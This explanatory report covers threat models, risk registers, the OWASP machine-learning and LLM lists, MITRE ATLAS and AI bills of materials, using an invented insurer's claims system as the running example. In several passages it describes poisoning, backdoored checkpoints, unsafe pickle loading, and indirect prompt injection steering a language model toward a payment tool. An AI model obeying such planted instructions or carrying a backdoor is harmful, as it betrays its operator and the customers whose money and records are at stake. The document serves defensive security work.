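# Threat taxonomies and component-level risk registers for machine learning systems

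## What are a threat model, a component inventory and a risk register?

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system and what its owners intend to do about it. A component inventory is a list of the system's separate parts, such as its software libraries, model files, datasets, outside services and tools. A risk register is a table that an organisation maintains over time, in which each row describes one risk and gives its score, owner, treatment and status. Security teams use the inventory to identify which parts someone could attack, threat modelling to work out how, and the register to keep track of what they found and decided.

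All three come from ordinary software security and risk management. Machine learning adds new kinds of parts to the inventory and new kinds of attack to the threat model.

### An example: the claims system

The following system is invented. An insurer handles damage claims with software that has six components:

1. an image classifier, which the insurer fine-tuned (trained further on its own photographs) from a downloaded checkpoint, a file that holds a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts;
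2. PyTorch, the open-source library that loads the classifier;
3. a training set, which grows as claims handlers decide claims;
4. a language model, which the insurer reaches through an outside provider's API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another);
5. a searchable store of policy documents;
6. a payment tool, which the language model may call.

*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal et al., 2024) distinguishes developers who fine-tune an open model from developers who build on a provider's API. A team that fine-tunes has to look after the data and training systems itself. A team that uses an API has neither to look after, but it depends on the provider to maintain the model and has little power to change how the model behaves. The insurer is in both positions, since it can inspect its classifier's file but not the language model's.

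### One flaw and the terms that describe it

PyTorch has traditionally saved models in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and with an unrestricted loader those instructions can call any function on the machine. Whoever prepares a checkpoint can therefore hide commands in it. PyTorch offers a restricted setting, `weights_only=True`, to protect against this. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in that setting in versions before 2.10.0. An attacker who persuaded someone to load a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run their own code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces the flaw to missing checks. The loader applied dictionary instructions to objects that were not dictionaries, and it did not catch files whose declared data size differed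 from the real one.

Seven terms describe different aspects of this case. The meanings of asset, control and risk below follow Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Data, people, devices, systems or facilities that an organisation needs for its business | The claim records and the server that runs the classifier |
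| Component | A separately identifiable part of a system | PyTorch; the classifier's checkpoint |
| Threat | A way in which someone or something could harm the system | An attacker publishes a malicious checkpoint and an engineer loads it |
| Weakness | A general type of flaw that makes a threat possible | Unsafe loading of untrusted files |
| Vulnerability | A specific flaw in a specific product or version | The missing checks in PyTorch before 2.10.0 |
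| Control | A safeguard or countermeasure | An upgrade to 2.10.0; a rule that engineers load files only from approved publishers |
| Risk | The effect of uncertainty on objectives, which teams usually express as likelihood and impact | How likely the attack is at this insurer, and what stolen records and halted claims would cost it |

The number CVE-2026-24747 comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier and lists the affected products and versions. A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists general types of flaw. GCVE (2026), another public database, links the PyTorch flaw to CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data (rebuilding objects from a file that may be malicious), and to CWE-94, code injection.

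The difference between a weakness and a vulnerability matters when a team marks something as fixed. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in the same setting, also labelled CWE-502, which affected PyTorch up to version 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the original advisory, which points out that PyTorch's documentation treated `weights_only=True` as safe and that people used it for that reason. The control itself therefore had a vulnerability. An insurer that moved to 2.6.0 in 2025 fixed that flaw but still had the later one, as Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists a 2.6.0 package as vulnerable to it. A register entry of "unsafe loading: fixed" after that upgrade would have been wrong, although the public record did not show this until January 2026.

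A serious vulnerability may still pose only a small risk. In an assessment dated 30 January 2026 and included in GCVE's entry, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rates the flaw's technical impact as total but records no exploitation. The risk is probably small for an insurer that loads one file a year on an isolated machine. It is larger if engineers try new downloads every week on a server that also holds claim records. Upgrading reduces the risk in both cases, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk.

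Sources differ on what "vulnerability" and "threat" mean. Quinn and colleagues count as a vulnerability any condition that enables a threat event, including a gullible employee or a flammable building. Security databases mostly use the narrower sense in the table, which suits a component inventory better because a team can check for such vulnerabilities by version number. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* warns that some security communities use "threat" to mean the attacker. A team that merges lists from several sources without settling these meanings will probably count some things twice.

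### What machine learning adds

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and an attacker typically looks for a mistake in the code or configuration, or steals a password. A machine learning model gets its rules from examples, so someone who can influence the training data, the weights or the inputs can change what the system does even if the code is correct.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, describe four techniques of this kind:

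- **Poisoning** means feeding false examples into training. A fraud ring could file many small claims with staged photographs; if the handlers approve them, the approvals enter the training set and the next version of the classifier learns that staged damage is genuine.
- **Evasion** means altering an input, such as a photograph, until the model misclassifies it, although it still looks normal to a person.
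- **Extraction** means querying a model many times and training a substitute on its answers.
- **Inference** means probing a model to learn something about its training data, for instance whether a particular customer's claim was among them.

Evasion, extraction and inference may require only the access of a legitimate user, who sends queries and observes the outputs. Poisoning usually requires some route into the training data, which the insurer provides by retraining on handled claims.

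The downloaded checkpoint can do harm by either route, and the two threats need different controls. Suppose the insurer has upgraded PyTorch and the file loads cleanly. The publisher may still have trained a backdoor into the weights, so that the classifier works normally except when a photograph contains a certain sticker, which makes it accept any damage as genuine. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, the upgrade does nothing to stop it, and a search of CVE records for the PyTorch version will not reveal it.

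Language models add their own input problem, indirect prompt injection. Pankajakshan and colleagues explain that an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, and the model treats them as commands instead of data. At the insurer, that material could be a claim form or a policy document, and the model that reads it can call the payment tool.

Foundjem and colleagues stress that machine learning systems still run on servers, networks and databases with all the usual faults. Older attacks therefore remain a threat, and patches and firewalls are still necessary. Against attacks on learned behaviour, they look to other defences, such as adversarial training (training on manipulated inputs) and differential privacy (adding noise so that outputs reveal little about any one record).

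### Threat modelling in four steps

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modeling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The usual procedure has four steps, which Shostack (2024) phrases as questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. A team asks what it is working on, what could go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it did a good job.

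Many teams describe a system with a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through it. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists four types of element in a basic diagram: external entities (outside people or systems), processes, data stores and the data flows between them. The paper's diagram of a small company's business intelligence system, which turns customers' e-mails into market reports, has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

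In a diagram of the claims system, claimants and the language model's provider would be external entities, the classifier would be a process, and the training set and policy documents would be data stores. PyTorch would probably not appear, because it sits inside the classifier's process, which is one reason to keep an inventory as well. However, an inventory may not show that handlers' decisions flow back into training. Shostack does not insist on this type of diagram and notes that teams also use state machines, message sequence charts and whiteboard sketches.

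STRIDE is Microsoft's checklist of six categories for finding threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each category with a security property that guards against it. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* applies the checklist to every element of the data flow diagram and to its interactions.

| Category | Property at stake | Example in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone approves claims with a handler's stolen password |
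| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes labels in the training set |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A handler denies approving a claim and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A claimant reads another customer's policy |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests makes the language model unavailable |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A claimant, who may only file claims, triggers a payment |

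The fit with learned behaviour is imperfect. *Threat modeling framework* defines tampering as changing data without authorisation, but the fraud ring above is authorised to submit claims and never touches the training set directly. Another Microsoft page defines tampering as malicious modification of data, which would arguably cover this case. An analyst using the narrower definition could easily miss the attack.

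Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider STRIDE insufficient for risks specific to generative AI. They also cite an earlier evaluation by Scandariato and others, in which analysts using STRIDE spent considerable time and still missed threats. Teams therefore often add catalogues of attacks on machine learning, such as the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS.

Shostack names four ways to respond to a threat: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. For the malicious checkpoint, the insurer could mitigate the threat by upgrading PyTorch, eliminate it by no longer loading files from outside, accept the risk, or transfer part of the cost through insurance of its own. Shostack's questions contain no separate step for deciding which threats matter most, but the risk management cycle that Quinn and colleagues describe places analysis and prioritisation between finding risks and responding to them. At that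 point, the threat model's output becomes entries in a register.

Shostack says the question about checking the result began as mechanical validation, which meant confirming that the team had a diagram, found threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. He later widened it to include whether the people involved thought the exercise was worthwhile and would do it again. Under the Manifesto, the job only has to be "good enough". Shostack thinks this standard is useful for beginners but distracts from the long-term view.

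### What a register row holds

Quinn and colleagues give a risk register template with these fields: an identifier, a priority, a description of the risk, a category, the likelihood, the impact, an exposure rating that combines the two, the type of response with its cost and description, an owner, and a status. Some organisations add a column for residual risk. One sample row covers the loss of a portable workstation containing digital designs, for example in a taxi. The likelihood is 0.8 and the impact 0.7, which gives an exposure of 56%. The response is to mitigate the risk with disk encryption, remote tracking and backups, at a cost of $275,000, and the row names an owner.

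The template has no column for the component and does not require a team to record risks by component. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Register* includes a definition under which a register covers "a given scope or organization", without specifying how large that scope should be. A team could write a single row for the whole claims system, but there are practical reasons to write one for each pair of component and threat.

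Vague risks are hard to analyze. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a stakeholder who says "I'm worried about floods". Nobody can assess that worry until the stakeholder names a cause, an affected asset and a consequence. "Someone could attack the claims system" is vague in the same way. A team can score and act on a more specific risk, such as "An engineer loads a malicious checkpoint with PyTorch older than 2.10.0, which runs code on the server and exposes claim records".

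Separate rows also make it easier to assign each risk to someone who can act on it. A platform team can upgrade PyTorch, but probably only the claims department can change how handlers' decisions enter the training set, and whoever manages the contract has to take up problems with the language model's provider. The rows can also close at different times. One may close on the day the insurer installs a new PyTorch release, while the row on poisoned training data stays open.

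Pairing every component with every threat category produces a long list. Six components and six STRIDE categories give up to 36 candidate threats, which are pairs that a method proposes and nobody has yet checked. The system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 46 diagram elements, so the same crude multiplication gives 276. Many of these pairs will turn out to be implausible. Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to set a minimum exposure below which a risk need not enter the register, and they suggest keeping supporting detail in a separate record so that the register stays a summary.

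Splitting a system into rows can also hide how the parts interact. The Manifesto warns against focusing too narrowly because parts of a model may depend on one another. In the claims system, for example, a planted instruction in a policy document is mostly a nuisance unless the language model that reads it can also send money. Quinn and colleagues recommend adding a row where two risks could occur together, and ask teams to look for cascades in which one event triggers the next. Shostack is warier of widening the view. He observes that some practitioners are troubled by threats that only appear at the level of the whole system, and that as they consider more of the system, the team doing the work can act on a smaller share of their analysis.

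## What do the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS record?

Analysts who find STRIDE too general for machine learning can use catalogues from OWASP and MITRE. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a largely volunteer community that writes short lists of common risks. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CVE and CWE, maintains ATLAS, a much larger collection of methods attackers use against AI systems.

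### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP's list for machine learning has ten entries, numbered ML01 to ML10. In draft version 0.3 (OWASP, 2023), each entry has a definition, advice on prevention, at least one attack scenario and sample ratings.

| Entry | Mechanism | Example in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input Manipulation Attack | The attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it | A claimant edits a photograph until the classifier finds damage that is not there |
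| ML02 Data Poisoning Attack | The attacker puts false examples or labels into the training data | An intruder relabels stored photographs |
| ML03 Model Inversion Attack | The attacker works backwards from a model's answers to information it holds | Someone reconstructs details of customers' photographs |
| ML04 Membership Inference Attack | The attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data | Someone learns that a neighbour once filed a claim |
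| ML05 Model Theft | The attacker obtains the model's parameters | A competitor copies the fine-tuned weights |
| ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | The attacker modifies or replaces a library, a model or its data before the victim uses it | An engineer installs a doctored copy of PyTorch |
| ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | The attacker trains bad behaviour into a model, which carries over when the model is adapted to another task | A backdoor in the checkpoint survives the insurer's fine-tuning |
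| ML08 Model Skewing | The attacker shifts the make-up of the training data, for example with false feedback | The fraud ring's approved claims enter the next training round |
| ML09 Output Integrity Attack | The attacker changes a result after the model has produced it | Someone changes "no damage" to "severe damage" before the handler sees it |
| ML10 Model Poisoning | The attacker changes the model's parameters directly | An intruder edits the classifier's stored weights |

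OWASP's draft defines ML04, membership inference, as manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which is closer to poisoning. The scenario and most of the advice under ML04 use the term's usual meaning, and the table follows that meaning. Under ML06, the draft recommends PEP 476 as a tool for verifying packages, but PEP 476 is a proposal about how Python checks certificates on web connections.

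The entries also overlap. The fraud ring from the previous section could fall under ML02 or ML08. OWASP describes the ML02 attacker as someone with access to the training data, and its scenarios include breaking into the storage system and bribing the people who label examples. In the ML08 scenario, a loan applicant sends false feedback to a lender's system, which then retrains on it. ML08 fits better because the fraud ring works in much the same way. ML08 also describes the case that an analyst could miss under Microsoft's narrower definition of tampering.

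A backdoored checkpoint is harder to classify because it fits three entries. Someone has supplied a bad model (ML06), the insurer has adapted it to a new task (ML07), and the backdoor is in the weights (ML10). OWASP's definitions overlap, so two analysts could reasonably file the same threat under different numbers. Extraction through queries doesn't fit any entry exactly. ML05 refers to the original parameters, which an attacker who trains a substitute on a model's answers never obtains. Most analysts would probably still file it under ML05, the nearest entry.

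OWASP's site still labelled the list a draft in July 2026 and warned that it was changing frequently. One entry, ML06, has appeared under three names. In August 2023, Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* listed it as "Corrupted Packages". Version 0.3 calls it "AI Supply Chain Attacks", while *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, a page from the financial industry group FINOS, uses "ML Supply Chain Attacks". The Japanese translation, OWASP's *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)*, also has a different definition, which extends to model hubs and the platforms on which engineers train and deploy models. The draft, the translation and the FINOS page all use the identifier ML06:2023, so a register that cites it should also note the version.

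Two newer OWASP AI projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, became flagship projects in March 2025, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, is also one of the machine learning draft's three lead authors. The AI Exchange groups threats by when they arise, so its *Development-time threats* covers the supply chain and the engineering environment together.

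### Why language-model applications have their own list

A planted instruction in a claim form is loosely a manipulated input, the subject of ML01, but OWASP's advice under that entry is hard for the insurer to follow. OWASP recommends training the model on adversarial examples and rejecting inputs with unexpected values or patterns. The insurer cannot retrain its provider's model, and it has no simple test for an unexpected sentence because claimants may write almost anything on a form. The machine learning list also has no entry for a model with too much power to act, which is the main worry about the payment tool.

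OWASP therefore publishes a separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* dates the first edition to 2023. The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added one entry on leaked system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and another on weaknesses in vector databases. These databases store text as lists of numbers so that a program can search it by meaning. They are common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The insurer's searchable store of policy documents probably works this way.

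The page for the 2026 edition from OWASP (2026) bears the date 3 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives 4 August as the publication date. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports this order:

1. **Prompt injection:** text that the model reads makes it act against its owner's wishes.
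2. **Sensitive information disclosure:** the model's output reveals personal or confidential data.
3. **Excessive agency:** the model has more tools or permissions than its task needs.
4. **Supply chain risks:** an outside model, dataset or piece of software is compromised.
5. **Data and model poisoning:** someone tampers with the training data or the model.
6. **Unbounded consumption:** requests use up computing power or money without a limit.
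7. **Misinformation:** the model produces false statements that people rely on.
8. **Hidden context exposure:** a user reads back instructions or other material meant only for the model.
9. **Vector and embedding weaknesses:** an attacker exploits the store from which the application retrieves text.
10. **Improper output handling:** another program acts on the model's output without checking it.

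OWASP kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition but changed the ranking of eight, and it widened "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure". Real Python likewise reports that excessive agency rose to third and improper output handling fell to tenth, and it attributes the rise of excessive agency to developers giving models more tools.

Prompt injection ranks first for the third edition running, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking method explains much of its high position. Cyber Security News reports that the project team gave a practitioner vote about 75% of the weight and incident data about 25%. The incident data came from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms. It covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify.

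With these weights, a risk can lead the list on votes alone. Suppose the team had scored each risk from 0 to 100 on both measures and taken a weighted average. A risk with 100 for votes and 20 for incidents would get 80. A risk with 80 for votes and 70 for incidents would get 77.5 and rank below it.

In support of the voters' view, Cyber Security News points out that an attacker can use any place where a model takes in untrusted text, even if nobody has reported an attack there. Incident counts may also be too low, since a company that finds an injected instruction in its own system doesn't have to report it to a public database. Neither argument shows how often such attacks succeed. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, quotes OWASP as writing that the vote and the data "parted ways in specific, useful places". First place on this list gives the insurer good reason to examine the path from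 claim forms to the payment tool, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools. Real Python gives goal hijacking and rogue agents as examples of risks that do not arise when a model answers a single question. The insurer's language model would probably need both lists, because it reads documents and can also start a payment.

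### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, a technique is a method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. ATLAS also lists mitigations for these techniques and case studies that describe which techniques criminals or researchers used in their attacks.

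MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, contains 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK:

- reconnaissance, resource development and initial access, by which an attacker prepares and gets in;
- execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion and credential access, by which the attacker runs code, keeps access, gains permissions, avoids detection and steals passwords;
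- discovery, lateral movement, collection, and command and control, by which the attacker explores the system, moves through it, gathers material and directs the machines under their control;
- exfiltration and impact, by which the attacker removes data or does damage.

The two tactics without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from knowing its internals fully to using a product that contains it. A claimant who uploads a photograph therefore has some access to the insurer's classifier. AI Attack Staging covers preparation against a particular model, such as training a substitute on which to test altered photographs. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, where defenders struggle to stop it.

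The malicious checkpoint from the previous section could appear in ATLAS as the following chain:

1. The attacker downloads a popular model (Acquire Public AI Artifacts).
2. The attacker hides commands in its file (Manipulate AI Model) and publishes the result.
3. The insurer takes the file into its system (AI Supply Chain Compromise).
4. An engineer loads the file and the commands run (User Execution).
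5. The commands send claim records to the attacker (Exfiltration via Cyber Means).

Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0010 for AI Supply Chain Compromise. Sub-techniques add three digits, as in AML.T0010.003. Techniques also have labels for the kinds of system they apply to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise", which covers ordinary business systems. An analyst could use these labels to shorten the list for the classifier, though many techniques have more than one. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, for instance, has all three AI labels.

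In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity field, which grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (a mock attack by testers) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The grade does not measure how difficult or common an attack is. In the July 2026 file, MITRE grades searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target as Feasible, the lowest grade, although anyone can read a published paper. A single real incident would meet the definition of Realized. A sub-technique's grade can also differ from its parent's. Among third-party displays of ATLAS data, insidejob's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* shows the whole technique as Realized, while PromptRiskDB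 shows its Container Registry sub-technique as only Demonstrated. An analyst who copies the parent's grade into a risk-register row about container images would overstate the evidence.

### How ATLAS has grown

MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021. According to the release notes (MITRE, 2021), 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics and several techniques came directly from ATT&CK. The first counts below come from those notes, and the September 2025 counts come from MITRE ATLAS. The November figures are from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog, and the May 2026 figures are from an index of the data file by MITRE (2026).

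| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |

The figure of 101 apparently leaves out sub-techniques, since the index names only top-level techniques in its sample. EC-Council, a training and certification company, gives 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the guide to the data files, shows that techniques and sub-techniques share one list, so a program that counts the entries will combine them. For the September 2025 release, that method would give 112 techniques instead of 66. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same counts for version 5.4.0 that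 Vectra AI gives for 5.1.0, so at least one of them may have matched the counts to the wrong release.

ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK, the framework it is modeled on. In October 2026, MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) listed 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks.

Much of the recent growth concerns agents. MITRE developed the agent techniques of September 2025 with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. These techniques include AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in an agent's memory or in an ongoing conversation, and RAG Credential Harvesting, in which an attacker searches the documents available to a model for passwords. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, an attacker gets data out by having the agent use one of its own tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool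 Invocation", a technique that applies to the insurer because its language model can call the payment tool.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the next phase. MITRE had started the Secure AI project in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. By the end of this phase in April 2026, the project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. It had also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and introduced a faster process for analysing new incidents. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* describes rapid investigations of this kind into OpenClaw, an autonomous agent.

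Faster releases help a catalogue keep up with new attacks, but references to it go out of date sooner. The companies that contribute see many attacks, but their experience may not be typical of a medium-sized insurer.

### Categories of risk and actions of attackers

OWASP's entries are categories of risk, whereas ATLAS techniques are things that an attacker does, so some entries in each catalogue have no match in the other. Suppose the insurer's language model wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage. This fits OWASP's misinformation category, but no ATLAS technique describes it because no attacker has done anything. Excessive agency, another OWASP category, is a flaw in a system's design that exists before anyone exploits it. Conversely, an attacker who reads the insurer's technical blog is using an ATLAS technique, but the reading alone harms nobody and has no natural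 place in OWASP's lists.

A team can use these lists in its register by keeping one row for each pair of component and threat, with the OWASP entry in the category column and the ATLAS techniques in the description. If it wrote one row per ATLAS technique instead, the malicious checkpoint would take up five rows, even though it is a single attack. Using one row per OWASP category would put a doctored PyTorch package and a backdoored checkpoint in the same row, because both fall under ML06.

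NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), last revised in 2025, offers a third vocabulary. It separates predictive from generative AI and classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In these terms, the fraud ring carries out a poisoning attack during training, aims to make the model give wrong answers, and controls only a small part of the data. This describes the attacker's position more precisely than "ML08" does, but NIST's taxonomy has no running list of incidents like the ATLAS case studies. Governments use both NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. A supply-chain guide by ASD (2025), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, maps its risks to the NIST taxonomy. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand copy of the guide, also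 refers readers to AML.T0010 in ATLAS.

### Linking ML06 to ATLAS

A crosswalk links the entries of one taxonomy to those of another, so that an organisation can compare a report in OWASP's terms with one in MITRE's. The supply chain is a good test of this, since both catalogues have an entry for it with nearly the same name.

The obvious match for ML06 is AML.T0010. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* reproduces its definition, in which an attacker gains initial access by compromising AI-specific parts of the supply chain. According to insidejob, the technique has six sub-techniques. Five of them compare with version 0.3 of ML06 as follows.

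| Sub-technique | What the attacker compromises | Relation to ML06 |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010.000 Hardware | The chips or devices on which models run | Outside OWASP's definition |
| AML.T0010.001 AI Software | Libraries and other software for machine learning | Inside; OWASP's scenario has a doctored copy of NumPy or scikit-learn |
| AML.T0010.002 Data | Public datasets, or labels from an outside service | Inside, but also fits ML02 |
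| AML.T0010.003 Model | A model that the victim obtains from elsewhere | Inside, but may also fit ML07 or ML10 |
| AML.T0010.004 Container Registry | A store of packaged software, in which the attacker overwrites an image | Inside if the image contains a library or model that the system uses |

The overlap with ML02 comes from the definitions. MITRE D3FEND's *Data* includes an attacker who changes the labels that an outside service produces for a private dataset, and OWASP's scenario for ML02 includes an attacker who bribes labellers. MITRE D3FEND's *Hardware* covers graphics processors and embedded devices, which OWASP's definition of ML06 does not mention. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Container Registry*, a container image may include a manipulated model, so one attack could fit two sub-techniques.

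This table still omits some relevant ATLAS techniques. An attacker may use Publish Poisoned Datasets or Manipulate AI Model before a supply chain attack, and the attack may then depend on User Execution. ATLAS lists these as separate techniques, but OWASP's ML06 entry covers everything from the attacker's changes to a package to the harm to the victim. One OWASP entry therefore corresponds to several ATLAS techniques under several tactics.

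Converting entries between ATLAS and OWASP loses information in both directions. If the insurer's register lists the checkpoint under AML.T0010.003 and someone converts it to OWASP's terms for a report to management, the row becomes "ML06". The report no longer shows that the problem was a model rather than a library, or at which stage of an attack it arises. If an analyst then converts the report back, ML06 maps to all of AML.T0010, so the analyst has to consider datasets and container images that the original row didn't cover.

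Converting a row from ML06 to ATLAS's AML.T0010 loses other information too. OWASP's entry describes a weakness, reliance on untrusted third-party code, and lists possible consequences such as stolen information or a model that fails. AML.T0010 describes how an attacker gets in, and its definition notes that the attacker sometimes needs further access to complete the attack. The conversion also drops OWASP's advice on ML06, such as checking package signatures and reviewing code. The insurer should keep the original description in the row and use the converted label as a search aid.

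### Crosswalks that others have published

ATLAS has its own crosswalk, since many of its entries include references to ATT&CK. It has the same difficulties on a smaller scale. In the July 2026 file, Search Open Technical Databases and its sub-techniques for preprint repositories and technical blogs all refer to ATT&CK technique T1596, but the sub-technique for journals and conference proceedings, under the same parent, has no reference. A program that followed only the explicit links would therefore find a match for reading a preprint but not for reading the published version of the same paper.

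Links can also become outdated. The April edition of MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) describes how ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into separate tactics. Three months later, ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic that linked to the old ATT&CK identifier.

Some crosswalks exist but contain little so far. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to defences through the digital objects both involve, such as files or network traffic. It includes AML.T0010 but does not yet define any such objects for it. A team looking there for defences against a malicious checkpoint would find none linked to the technique, even though ordinary measures such as upgrading PyTorch would help.

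OWASP maps the 2026 LLM list to ATLAS, CWE, NIST's frameworks and its own list for agents. These mappings help with the insurer's language model, but the classifier and its training set fall mainly under the machine learning list.

IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source toolkit, links IBM's catalogue of AI risks to several others, including OWASP's LLM list. Each link has a type, such as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. If the links for ML06 had types, AI Software would be a narrower match and Data only a related one, because Data also belongs partly to ML02. Types cannot restore the details that a conversion drops, but they would help an analyst avoid treating every link as an equivalence. People can still disagree about the right type, especially while OWASP's definitions overlap.

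The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, has a risk map that grew out of Google's Secure AI Framework. The map lists the components of an AI system alongside risks and controls, and links them to outside frameworks such as ATLAS, STRIDE and OWASP's LLM list. A team can start with a part of its system, such as a model or a data store, and work towards the relevant entries in each framework. This is closer to the insurer's task than a link between two catalogues, provided the team knows which components it has.

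## What does an inventory of machine learning components contain?

A team identifies its components by compiling a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the parts of a piece of software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which some standards call an ML-BOM or an "SBOM for AI", extends that list to models and datasets.

### What an SBOM entry records

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner agencies, lists the fields that every entry should have. The table applies the main fields to PyTorch and assumes that the insurer still runs version 2.6.0.

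| Field | Entry for PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Name | PyTorch |
| Version | 2.6.0 |
| Producer | The PyTorch project |
| Identifier | `pkg:pypi/torch@2.6.0` |
| Hash | A short code computed from the package file, which changes if anyone alters the file |
| Dependencies | Jinja2, NetworkX and the other libraries that PyTorch needs |
| Licence | BSD-3-Clause |

The identifier is a package URL (PURL), which combines a package's origin, name and version. A program can use it to look up PyTorch 2.6.0 in a vulnerability database and find CVE-2026-24747, although such lookups sometimes fail. The 2021 edition of the minimum elements asked for a "supplier", which CISA changed to "producer" because "supplier" was ambiguous, particularly for companies that only distribute software.

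An SBOM should also include the dependencies of each dependency. If researchers report a flaw in a library that is not on the list, the insurer should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect its system. That conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete, so CISA asks authors to mark each missing value as unknown or withheld.

CISA lets an SBOM leave out files that are not code. A tool could reasonably omit a checkpoint because it looks like data, but a checkpoint saved as a pickle file can run commands when an engineer loads it.

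### What an AIBOM adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) groups the contents of an AIBOM into seven clusters, which cover the inventory document, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

A model's entry has a name, version, producer and hash, much like a software library's. It also describes the model's training, known limitations and lineage (the earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from). The entry for the whole system describes how data moves between components and which outside services they use. The insurer could use this entry to record that approved claims flow back into the training set.

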